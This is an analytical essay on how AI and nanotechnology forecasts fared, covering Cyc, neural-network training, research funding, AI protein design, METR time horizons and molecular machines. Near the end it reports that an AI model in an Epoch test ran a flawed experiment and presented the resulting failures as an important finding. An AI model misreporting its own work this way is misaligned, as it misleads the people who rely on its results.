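Lenat's Cyc project, which he started in 1984, is the most serious attempt to write common sense by hand. It grew out of his disappointment with Eurisko, an earlier program of his that improved its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI and wanted to match or surpass it. Lenat, however, had watched Eurisko run out of useful discoveries and concluded that a program needs a great deal of common sense before it can learn much for itself. He planned to have his staff write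 that common sense until Cyc knew enough to continue by reading.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff took random pieces of text and looked for things the writer had assumed readers would know. In one example, someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers know whose head it is because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would generalise this to animals, write it in a logical language, check whether it contradicted anything already in Cyc, and decide in which contexts it applied. Staff then added further rules, such as that an animal normally has only one head and keeps it for life.

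A well-chosen general rule could save Cyc's staff a lot of work. They would have needed around a hundred million rules to tell Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and to do the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, which was to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

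Cyc needed far more rules than Lenat had expected. The University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) give his early estimate as 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The slides report that by 2017 Cyc had 21 million axioms and rules and had taken about 1,000 person-years and $120 million. Lenat and Marcus put the labour at 2,000 person-years over four decades. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, gives the same labour figure, with 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million.

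Two thousand person-years of 2,000 hours each, spread over 30 million rules, comes to about eight minutes per rule. Around 1990, Lenat's team had expected to need about 80 minutes per rule. The staff ended up with over a hundred times as many rules as the early estimate, but Cyc never began educating itself as Lenat had planned. This makes it hard to blame the failure simply on a lack of labour.

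Hiring more people might not have helped. Cycorp tried larger teams and generally found that total output fell, because the work became less coherent and the chains of management grew longer. This counts against the ordering argument, which depends on the assumption that a big enough programming effort would eventually succeed.

Yudkowsky had proposed spreading the work among volunteers. Open Mind Common Sense, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected more than a million facts in English from over 15,000 people between 1999 and 2016, but it did not produce a mind either. Its volunteers contributed facts, not code, so the project tested only part of his plan.

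Cyc's staff also had to write methods for using the knowledge. A general method for drawing conclusions was far too slow, so they wrote more than 1,100 specialised ones, including one for balancing chemical equations. They kept the general method as a last resort until they noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

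The project did produce a usable product. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company selling Cyc described using it to find suitable hospital patients and to look for insider trading. Cyc flagged one possible case after inferring from an old organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other and so probably knew each other. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs among the organisations that sought its help. These uses are specialised, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence.

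Lenat and Marcus defended Cyc as trustworthy because it can show each step of its reasoning and where each fact came from. The chatbots of 2023 could not do this reliably, and Lenat and Marcus proposed combining them with Cyc. This is a good reason to keep some hand-written knowledge, but it doesn't show that people could write a whole mind this way. Lenat and Marcus doubted that language could fully express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A person knows many such things, and no one has found a practical way to write them down as rules.

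### Kassan's 25 million copies of Windows

The computer scientist Peter Kassan made the sceptical case in *Skeptic* magazine in 2006 and was scathing about Cyc. Lenat had predicted that by 1994 it would hold 30–50% of the knowledge people share and would be reading for itself, and that by 2001 it would match the breadth and depth of human knowledge. None of this had happened. Kassan also quoted R. V. Guha, Lenat's main collaborator, who left in 1994 and said the following year that people generally regarded Cyc as a failure.

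Kassan's main calculation was about simulating the brain. The human cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses. If each took just one line of code:

10¹⁵ lines ÷ 40 million lines in Windows = 25 million

He wrote that the chance of finishing a project 25 million times the size of Windows is effectively zero. He also estimated that the program would contain about 20 trillion errors, based on an observed minimum of 2.5 errors per function point.

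Yudkowsky's estimate was smaller than Kassan's by a factor of about 300 million. At the 125 lines per function point that Kassan used, his 25,000 function points come to about 3 million lines of code, or one-thirteenth as many as in Windows. The estimates differ because Kassan counted every connection in a grown brain, while Yudkowsky counted the parts of the brain's design, which by his estimate take up about 5 megabytes of the genome.

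Kassan anticipated this objection. He conceded that a fairly simple program might be enough if the data describing the neurons and synapses held all the complexity, but said that "the distinction between the program and the data is unimportant." His calculation depends on this claim. Large software projects fail because people have to write the code, agree on what it should do and find one another's mistakes. If a machine can fill in the data, nobody has to manage a project of 10¹⁵ lines, and the failure rates of human projects don't apply.

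In 2006 it was reasonable to doubt that machines could do this on a useful scale. Kassan described a typical artificial neural network as having at most 64 inputs and usually no more than about a hundred connections. He also argued that faster computers wouldn't help, because there were no programs for them to run.

His argument about testing was stronger. Testers of ordinary software can check it against a specification, but the builders of a neural network have only a vague description of what it should learn. Even an 8-by-8 grid of black or white squares has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion, so nobody can try them all. When a network gets something wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Builders of much larger networks still have this problem, though they have built useful ones anyway.

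### How training changes the sum

A trained network stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers but don't choose the values. For a language model, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. The program sets the parameters to random values.
2. It takes a passage of text and uses the network to calculate a probability for every possible next word.
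3. It looks up the actual next word and calculates the loss, which is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to that word. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7.
4. It works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.
5. It repeats this on more text, often trillions of words.

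Step 4 in symbols, for a parameter w, a loss L and a small step size η, is:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

A network trained in this way can learn that barns don't have heads, because parameters that reflect this difference between horses and barns better predict the sentences about them in the training text. No employee has to notice the fact or write it down. But, as Lenat and Marcus complained, nobody can look up the rule afterwards or check where it came from.

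In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published nanochat, the complete code for training a small chatbot and talking to it. The code is about 8,000 lines long, and the standard version produces a network with 561 million parameters, or about 70,000 per line. To make a larger network, the user changes one setting for its depth and pays for more computing, so the parameter count can double or triple without anyone writing more code. If a mind had to be coded by hand, one with three times the content should take at least three times the labour to write.

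The 8,000 lines rely on PyTorch, a much larger library of code that many people have built over the years, and nanochat's chatbot is far below human level. Leading laboratories need far more software to run training on many thousands of chips at once. But that software mostly handles machines and data, and its length depends little on how many facts the network will learn.

Training still relied on the labour of writing down human knowledge, but other people had already done it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the network underlying its R1 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One person writing a thousand words an hour, full-time, would need more than five million years to produce that much text. Yudkowsky had wanted to spread the content of a mind "across the shoulders of a planet". In a sense this happened, but the contributors were writing web pages,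 books and code for their own purposes, and most had no idea they were helping to build an AI.

Training still involves some handwork, as laboratories pay people to write model answers, rate a network's replies and set it problems. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 people who did such work, from what was then its largest team. The job is somewhat like that of Cyc's staff, but a network can generalise from examples, so the workers don't have to cover every case.

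In 2000, Yudkowsky rejected the view that fairly simple principles might be enough to build AI, given plenty of hardware and knowledge. Training also resembles that approach. He was right that building AI would take a lot of clever engineering, but he expected engineers to design the mind's parts. Most of their work has instead gone into making training larger, faster and more stable.

### Birds and aircraft

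Aircraft are the standard example of machines that match an animal's ability without copying its structure. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, whereas an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from an engine. This design is much easier to build than a flapping wing, and it can carry hundreds of people faster than any bird can fly. Someone who estimated the difficulty of flight by counting feathers and muscles would have greatly overestimated it. Kassan's count of synapses may overestimate the difficulty of human-level AI in the same way, since a machine might do a person's intellectual work without a counterpart for each synapse.

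Kassan instead contrasted the progress of aircraft with that of AI. He pointed out that there were helicopters, jets and commercial airlines within fifty years of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, while fifty years of AI research had produced only promises and failures. The comparison is unfair because he counted from the first success for aircraft but from the start of research for AI. George Cayley had sketched an aircraft with a fixed wing and separate propulsion in 1799, more than a century before the Wright brothers flew.

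The analogy with aircraft fails in several ways. An aeroplane is useful even though it matches only some of a bird's abilities and can't land on a twig, find its own food or produce young. Human-level AI has to match the full range of a person's intellectual work.

The Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel and use the results to shape a wing. AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts which abilities a network will acquire, so they often have to train it to find out.

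Finally, language models learn from what people have written, whereas aeroplanes were not built by training them on recordings of birds. The models therefore copy much of what brains produce, though not how brains are built, which probably makes them more like people than an aeroplane is like a bird. Because they learn from human writing, their success also doesn't show that engineers could have designed a mind from first principles.

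### Did AI need large teams after all?

The leading laboratories employ many people. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in mid-2025, and Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, published that year, lists more than 3,000 authors. If each author had worked on the models for one year, the total would be over 3,000 person-years, more than Cyc took in four decades and several times the estimates based on Yudkowsky's function points. But many of them probably contributed only part of their time.

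Much smaller groups have also built strong systems. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 lists about 200 authors. The network has 671 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. The company put the cost of the final training run for the underlying network at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also benefited from what other laboratories had published, so the size of its team shows how many people it took to nearly match the leading systems rather than to develop them first.

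Research teams have grown much more slowly than the networks they train. AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, had 60 million parameters, and its paper had three authors. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and its paper had 31 authors. Between AlexNet and R1, the number of parameters rose about 11,000-fold and the number of authors about 67-fold. These counts are crude measures of a mind's complexity and the labour of building it. But if people had to write the contents by hand, the number of parameters could hardly have grown so much faster than the number of authors.

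Programmers receive less than half of the money. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. Even if all 3,000 employees had been researchers paid $100,000 a month, their pay would have come to only $1.8 billion. Computing accounts for most of the rest. In 2000, Yudkowsky doubted that any one project with realistic funding could build a mind, and few people then would have called a budget of this size realistic. His original view of the funding needed has held up better than his later hope for a small private team, though he didn't foresee how much of the money would go to computing.

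AI has also started to do the programming. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that AI suggestions accounted for well over 30% of the company's new code. That October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's model Claude was writing about 90% of the code on most of its teams. Yudkowsky had expected a programming assistant to be AI's first big product and to attract the companies that would write the rest of the mind. The assistants that arrived came from networks that had already learned from enormous amounts of text and code. The percentages overstate how much labour the companies saved, because engineers still had to decide what to build and check what the AI had written.

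## How progress in one technology speeds up the others

When a technology arrives depends on how much work remains and how fast people do it. That pace can change when funding increases or another technology supplies better tools, so someone could judge the difficulty of every technology correctly and still get the order wrong.

### Forecasts that assume nothing else arrives

The dates in Yudkowsky's 2000 plan assumed that work would continue at its current pace and that none of the other technologies on his list had arrived. He called this CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". His date for AI therefore assumed no help from nanocomputers.

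Each date on the list was based on the assumption that none of the other technologies had arrived yet. This holds only for the technology that comes first, so the earliest date is more trustworthy than the rest. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology about ten years ahead of AI. If he was right about nanotechnology, his date for AI was probably too late, because AI researchers could have used nanocomputers for much of the decade in between. Anyone who reads the list as a timetable will therefore overestimate the gaps between the technologies.

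The dates also assume a constant pace, which Yudkowsky hoped to change. He thought AI was easy to invest in and accelerate. He didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a programmer needs little to get started. He knew of at least three possible part-time volunteers and thought they could begin with no money, though slowly. He guessed that $300,000 would keep a small project going for three years. He estimated that uploading was about four times as far away as nanotechnology and thought it was much harder to accelerate, so he considered it basically impossible to develop uploading first.

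### A constructed example

The following example is made up, although its starting distances roughly match those in Yudkowsky's plan. Suppose AI needs 20 years of work at today's pace and nanotechnology needs 10. Let r(t) be the pace of work at time t, with today's pace equal to 1. A technology that needs W years of work arrives at the time T when the work done adds up to W:

∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt = W

With no outside help, nanotechnology arrives in year 10 and AI in year 20. Now suppose that nanocomputers quadruple the pace of AI research from year 10 onwards. AI still has 10 years of work left at that point, which takes 2.5 years at the new pace:

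10 + 10 ÷ 4 = 12.5

AI arrives 7.5 years sooner than it otherwise would, but it's still second. Suppose instead that investors triple the pace of AI research from the start:

20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7

AI now arrives first, even though it takes twice as much work as nanotechnology.

Nanocomputers could never have reversed the order in this example, however powerful they were, because researchers had to wait for nanotechnology before they could use them. Help from a finished technology can only narrow the gap. Reversing the order requires help that starts earlier, such as money or useful by-products of an unfinished technology. If investors triple the pace of AI research after s years, AI arrives in year s + (20 − s) ÷ 3, which is before year 10 only if s is less than 5. If they wait until year 6, AI arrives in year 10.7, after nanotechnology.

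AI could also speed up nanotechnology. If AI arrives in year 6.7 and then quadruples the pace of work on nanotechnology, the remaining 3.3 years of work take about ten months, and nanotechnology arrives in year 7.5. So if each technology greatly speeds up the other, they should arrive fairly close together whichever comes first. That fits the short gap in Kurzweil's forecast.

### Nanocomputers and ordinary chips

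Yudkowsky based his hopes for brute force partly on chess. He believed that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second when it beat Kasparov, who examined about two, and he speculated that the machine was about a billionth as smart. (IBM's figure was about 200 million positions a second, so a hundred-millionth would have been closer.) If speed can make up for such a large gap in intelligence, a crude seed AI might reach human intelligence on fast enough hardware. He added that the program would need enough understanding to see what to improve, and he left open whether brute force alone could reach that level.

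Yudkowsky expected nanocomputers to be among the first products of nanotechnology. He thought superhuman AI might follow almost immediately if programmers had a brute-force AI ready. But in the July 2000 debate over Fabulich's claim that nanotechnology needed AI, Yudkowsky worried that governments would classify nanocomputers as military material and keep them from AI researchers.

Bradbury, in the same Fabulich thread, observed that many ordinary computers could together match a nanocomputer's capacity. Yudkowsky had suggested that the first nanomaterials might cost millions of dollars a gram and that only nanocomputers would be worth the expense, but Bradbury thought nobody would pay much more for a nanocomputer than for ordinary machines that did the same work. This also weakens the link from nanotechnology to AI, because an AI researcher with enough money doesn't have to wait for nanocomputers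 if the work can be divided among many machines.

Hall's 2006 essay *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* estimates how much sooner a buyer could get enough computing power for human-level AI by spending more. It uses estimates that a human-equivalent machine would need 10 to 10,000 trillion operations a second. Hall projected that a thousand dollars would buy 1 trillion operations a second in 2010 and 1,000 trillion in 2020. But a company might reasonably pay a million dollars for a machine that made good business decisions, and that would buy 1,000 trillion in 2010. Spending a thousand times as much therefore saves ten years, and by the same reasoning, spending a billion dollars saves twenty. Hall expected nanotechnology to help keep chips improving, but he thought runaway AI might well be the first of the big dangers to arrive because it didn't need full molecular manufacturing.

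Hall and Bradbury were right about the hardware. AI companies train their models on large numbers of chips from conventional factories. The manufacturers project patterns of light onto coated silicon, then etch material away and deposit new layers. The smallest features are nanometres across, so the chips count as nanotechnology under the US government's loose definition. But they are made with what Drexler called bulk technology, since no machine places the atoms one by one. AI has benefited enormously from nanotechnology in the loose sense, without any contribution from assemblers.

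Bradbury was less accurate about demand. He expected companies to demonstrate molecular computers within about eight years, but thought users might not get them for a long time because no existing software needed that much speed, except perhaps physical simulations. Training neural networks later created demand for as much speed as companies could sell. The graphics processors that revived neural networks had been developed mainly for video games, which were not on Yudkowsky's list of technologies to watch.

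### Where the money went

When President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, he described molecular computers the size of a teardrop and as powerful as the fastest supercomputers. The programme began with about $500 million. According to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, the highest estimate of its total funding since 2001 is a little over $45 billion, or roughly $1.8 billion a year. The essay estimates that AI has received at least ten times that total, mostly from private sources. For the 2025 fiscal year, the government requested just over $2.2 billion for the nanotechnology programme. OpenAI alone reportedly spent three times as much on research and development in the first half of 2025.

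The comparison is rough because the $45 billion leaves out spending by other governments and private companies. Investors have put a lot of money into nanoscale products such as chips, displays and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. If every chip factory counted as nanotechnology, the totals would be very different, and part of the AI money would count twice. For assemblers, though, the imbalance is probably even larger, since little of the public programme's money went to them.

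The growth figures Alexander used in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* give a rough estimate of how much the extra spending sped up AI. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms accounted for about threefold of that, which leaves about 3.6-fold from more computing. Chips that double in power every eighteen months improve only 1.6-fold a year, so the remaining 2.2-fold had to come mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer. Without that part, effective compute would have grown about 4.8-fold a year, and Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude would take 12 ÷ log₁₀(4.8) ≈ 18 years instead of 12.

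By this estimate, the growth in spending on computing sped AI up by about half, much less than the tripling in the constructed example. The estimate probably understates the effect of money, because investors also paid for the researchers who improved the algorithms and the computers they tested their ideas on. But nobody can more than double spending every year for very long.

Investment was also partly a result of progress in AI. Most of the money came after neural networks had started to beat other methods, so it can't explain why they worked in the first place. Late investment doesn't change the order of arrival in the constructed example, but in reality it still could, because assemblers had not arrived.

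### Whether nanotechnology needs AI

Drexler expected automated engineering to speed up the assembler, and Fabulich thought nanotechnology would be of little use without AI to direct it. Bradbury replied that anyone who believed nanotechnology required AI hadn't thought it through very well. He wanted the kind of software that chip designers already had:

- a large library of molecular parts, such as gears, pumps and motors, each containing a few hundred thousand to a few million atoms
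- a language for describing a design in terms of those parts
- "matter compilers" to turn the description into something an assembler could build
- tools for checking the design first

Bradbury thought security was the only job that might need something vaguely like AI. Somebody would have to notice if a person hid dangerous parts in several innocent-looking designs, then took the products apart and combined the pieces. He also pointed out that biologists were working out, without much AI, how cells build themselves.

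This dispute is partly about words, because Drexler would have called much of Bradbury's software "technical AI". The rest is about whether design tools need anything close to human intelligence. Chip design supports Bradbury's view that they don't, since engineers have designed chips with billions of transistors using libraries of standard parts and programs that check the layout.

But Bradbury admitted that the semiconductor industry had taken a long time to develop its tools. He didn't expect nanotechnology to develop its own quickly "unless there is some breakthrough in software development times". AI that writes programs could be that breakthrough, so it could speed up nanotechnology without designing molecules itself.

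Bradbury also worried about a shortage of designers. If assemblers arrived in 2010, as one entrepreneur had predicted, the engineers who would work with them were just starting high school in 2000, and Bradbury doubted that many were planning such a career. Eight years after Drexler published *Nanosystems*, his technical book on nanotechnology, nobody had produced an atom-by-atom design for a nanocomputer, although Bradbury believed the necessary software existed. AI could help a lot with design, even if nanotechnology doesn't strictly need it, because one trained model can do the work of many designers at once.

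Early designs are useful only if they bring the assembler closer. Freitas and Merkle thought they would, because nobody is likely to build an assembler without a design, and making feasible designs widely available should shorten development significantly. They also gave the opposing argument, that even a complete and correct design doesn't help while experimenters lack the skill to build it. The same objection applies to designs from an AI. Proteins are the best test of how much automated design can do, because cells can already build them.

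### From folding proteins to designing them

In 1986, the best computer programs couldn't predict how a long natural protein would fold. Drexler compared the problem to a jigsaw puzzle with no picture, whose pieces seem to fit about equally well in many wrong arrangements. He reported that some biochemists had lost hope of designing proteins soon, but others had already designed short chains of a few dozen amino acids that attached to other molecules as planned.

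AI has since largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. The program compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. When two positions tend to change together during evolution, the amino acids there are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold's network learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from such patterns by training on about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

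Protein design followed soon afterwards. RFdiffusion, a specialised model from the biochemist David Baker's laboratory, learned from known protein structures. It generates new protein shapes by starting from random positions and gradually refining them.

General-purpose models can now do some of the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reported that the company's models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. For one target, the model first proposed ways a designed protein might interact with it, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, described the main experiment, in which GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to bind to five human proteins. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs,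 and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared this with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. The two figures come from partly different targets, so they only suggest that the specialised model was better. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and choose which candidates to test. It did much better when it started from proteins that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 70% bound their target. On a computer test of building a protein around a given structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, RFdiffusion 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 slightly less than RFdiffusion.

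OpenAI also has a model made specifically for biology, GPT-Rosalind, which can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. On a test that covers reviewing the literature and planning laboratory procedures, it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks. The advantage is modest, but the tasks are much broader than protein folding.

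These results matter for Drexler's route to nanotechnology because his first machines were to be sets of proteins that stick together in the right places. A protein that binds to a chosen spot on another protein forms one joint of such a machine. If a simple machine needs ten joints and each design has a 10.9% chance of working, the chance that ten untested designs all work is about one in four billion. But a laboratory that can test each joint separately needs on average only about nine designs per joint, or 92 altogether. AI has made the designs much easier to produce, but builders still have to test them.

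### What laboratory work still limits

The Onava experiments tested only the beginning of what a useful protein has to do. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. Specificity matters for protein machines as well as for drugs, because a joint that sticks to the wrong part could jam the machine. The results also varied a lot between targets, with 18 of the 35 successes for one target and only one for another. The designers could not have known which designs would work without making them.

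Building with individual atoms is slower still. In 1989, IBM researchers took 22 hours to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, at four degrees above absolute zero. At that pace, one of Bradbury's smaller molecular parts, with 300,000 atoms, would take more than 21 years of continuous work. Better design software would hardly shorten that. The chemist Richard Smalley thought the problem was more basic, because a manipulator's atoms would stick to the atom being moved and there wouldn't be room for enough manipulators. If he was right, AI would have to help researchers find another method rather than speed up Drexler's.

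The work that AI can't accelerate limits the total speed-up. If laboratory work takes half of a ten-year project and its pace doesn't change, the project will still take five years even if AI does everything else instantly. In general, if laboratory work takes a fraction f of the original time, AI can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/f. AI could therefore quadruple the pace of nanotechnology, as in the constructed example, only if laboratory work took up no more than a quarter of the original time.

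Work that AI can't speed up is a serious difficulty for the most ambitious forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring about a century of technological progress in just a few years. If "a few" means four, progress has to be 25 times as fast, so work that AI can't speed up could make up at most 4% of the total. AI would therefore have to transform laboratory work too. It can already reduce the number of experiments by proposing better candidates, and it could run more of them in parallel with robots, but it can't do much to shorten a test that has to follow patients for five years.

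Most AI experiments are programs, so a company can run more of them by buying more chips, and it can copy a successful result in minutes. Researchers working on cells or assemblers have to make each physical sample and wait for it to react or grow. This difference probably explains much of why Yudkowsky found AI easier to accelerate. Ranking the three technologies by complexity leaves out this advantage.

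## The dated forecasts and the order in which things arrived

The dates in a forecast and the order it predicts need separate scores, because a forecaster who expects nanotechnology in 2010 and AI in 2020 can get both dates wrong and still be right that nanotechnology comes first.

Drexler was reluctant to give a date. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* reports that he was uncomfortable when Al Gore asked him at a Senate hearing when nanotechnology would arrive, because he hated predicting how long people would take to do something. The date of 2015 comes from a 1995 magazine article that Yudkowsky cited. Elon University's collection of old predictions includes a similar one from 1993, in which Drexler expected computing devices to shrink to molecular size. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave dates for hardware and outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first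 third of this century.

In the table, "missed" means the date passed before the technology arrived in its strong sense, and "open" means the date has not yet passed.

| Forecaster | Year made | Technology | Predicted date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputer as powerful as a brain | By about 2010 | Met |
| Drexler | 1993 | Molecular-scale computing devices | About 2015 | Missed |
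| Vinge | 1993 | Minds that surpass humans | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Drexler | 1995 | Nanotechnology | 2015 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap computer as powerful as a brain | 2020s | Met |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2004–2024 | Met |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Nanotechnology | 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | AI | 2020 | Missed |
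| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Brain emulation | 2040 | Open |
| Joy | 2000 | Breakthrough leading to assemblers | By about 2020 | Missed |
| Joy | 2000 | Intelligent robot | By about 2030 | Open |
| Brown | 2000 | Basic nanotechnology | 2010–2030 | Open |
| Brown | 2000 | Brain emulation | 2030–2050 | Open |
| IEET column | About 2005 | General-purpose molecular manufacturing | By about 2015 | Missed |
| Lenat | About 2005 | Singularity | By about 2015 | Missed |
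| Kurzweil | 2005 | Molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | About 2029 | Open |
| Hall | About 2009 | Human-level AI | About 2019 | Missed |
| Hall | About 2009 | Nanotechnology | About 2029 | Open |

### How close AI is to human level

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress in time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave models the same tasks. In March 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, meaning that they completed about half of the tasks that took people that long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6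 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That score was enough for a gold medal. AI has since solved research problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

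Ordinary office work has proved harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

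*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a typical mistake from an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A new employee might also allow too little text, but a good one would probably notice the problem before writing up the results.

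However, the result of no passes slightly exaggerates the gap. Hong and her colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task that a model learns to do, models will keep failing all the remaining tasks until they can do nearly the whole job.

METR found a similar weakness in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, works best where a program can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction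 was a good choice.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argued that extrapolations from METR's tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 show its agents completing, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is roughly a 50% horizon of a few hours, compared with METR's 27 hours.

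To use these ratios in a forecast, we have to convert them into years. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag METR's tasks by about 18 months if horizons on both grew at METR's rate. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the lag may be longer and may be growing.

Errors in METR's measurements matter even less for the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though it could be biased if the harder tasks had stronger human testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

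People disagree about what to call AI at this level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) disputed this. Mowshowitz quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), or "jagged AGI", because it is far better at some things than at others.

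Even very optimistic forecasters think an important threshold is still ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They meant, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They had shortened their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

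Human-level AI in the strong sense therefore seems close but has not quite arrived. Someone who only required a machine to do most of a person's intellectual work, or to beat most people at hard problems, could reasonably say it has arrived.

### Whether anyone has built an assembler

Nobody has built an assembler or anything close to one. *Nanotechnology's spring*, in Works in Progress, reports Hall's view that standard physics allows nanotechnology in the strong sense. Researchers can now place individual atoms quite well, but they cannot build complex systems from them.

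Zyvex shows how far nanotechnology has come. MIT Technology Review described it in its early days as a startup that intended to build Drexler's assembler. Yudkowsky thought it was important to get to know the company so that his group would have access to nanotechnology when the breakthrough happened. In 2022 its successor, Zyvex Labs, started selling a machine that draws patterns less than a nanometre wide on silicon.

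In this method, researchers cover a silicon surface with hydrogen, then use a sharp metal tip to knock off hydrogen atoms at chosen places. When they let in a gas that contains phosphorus, it sticks only to the bare spots. In December 2025, Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, reported using this kind of patterning to make a quantum processor with 11 qubits, the quantum version of bits. Nine of the qubits were the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, and two were electrons. The method controls single atoms, but the tip makes a flat pattern a few atoms at a time. It can't build a solid machine with moving parts, let alone another tip.

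Chemists have made more progress with molecular machines that work in liquid. Three of them, Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa, won the Nobel Prize in 2016 for molecules with parts whose movement can be controlled. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a machine that works like a simple ribosome. A ring moves along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids in the order it meets them, and joins them into a short chain. Each addition took about 12 hours, whereas a ribosome adds 15 to 20 amino acids a second. The chemist also has to build the amino acid sequence into the thread, so each new product requires a new machine.

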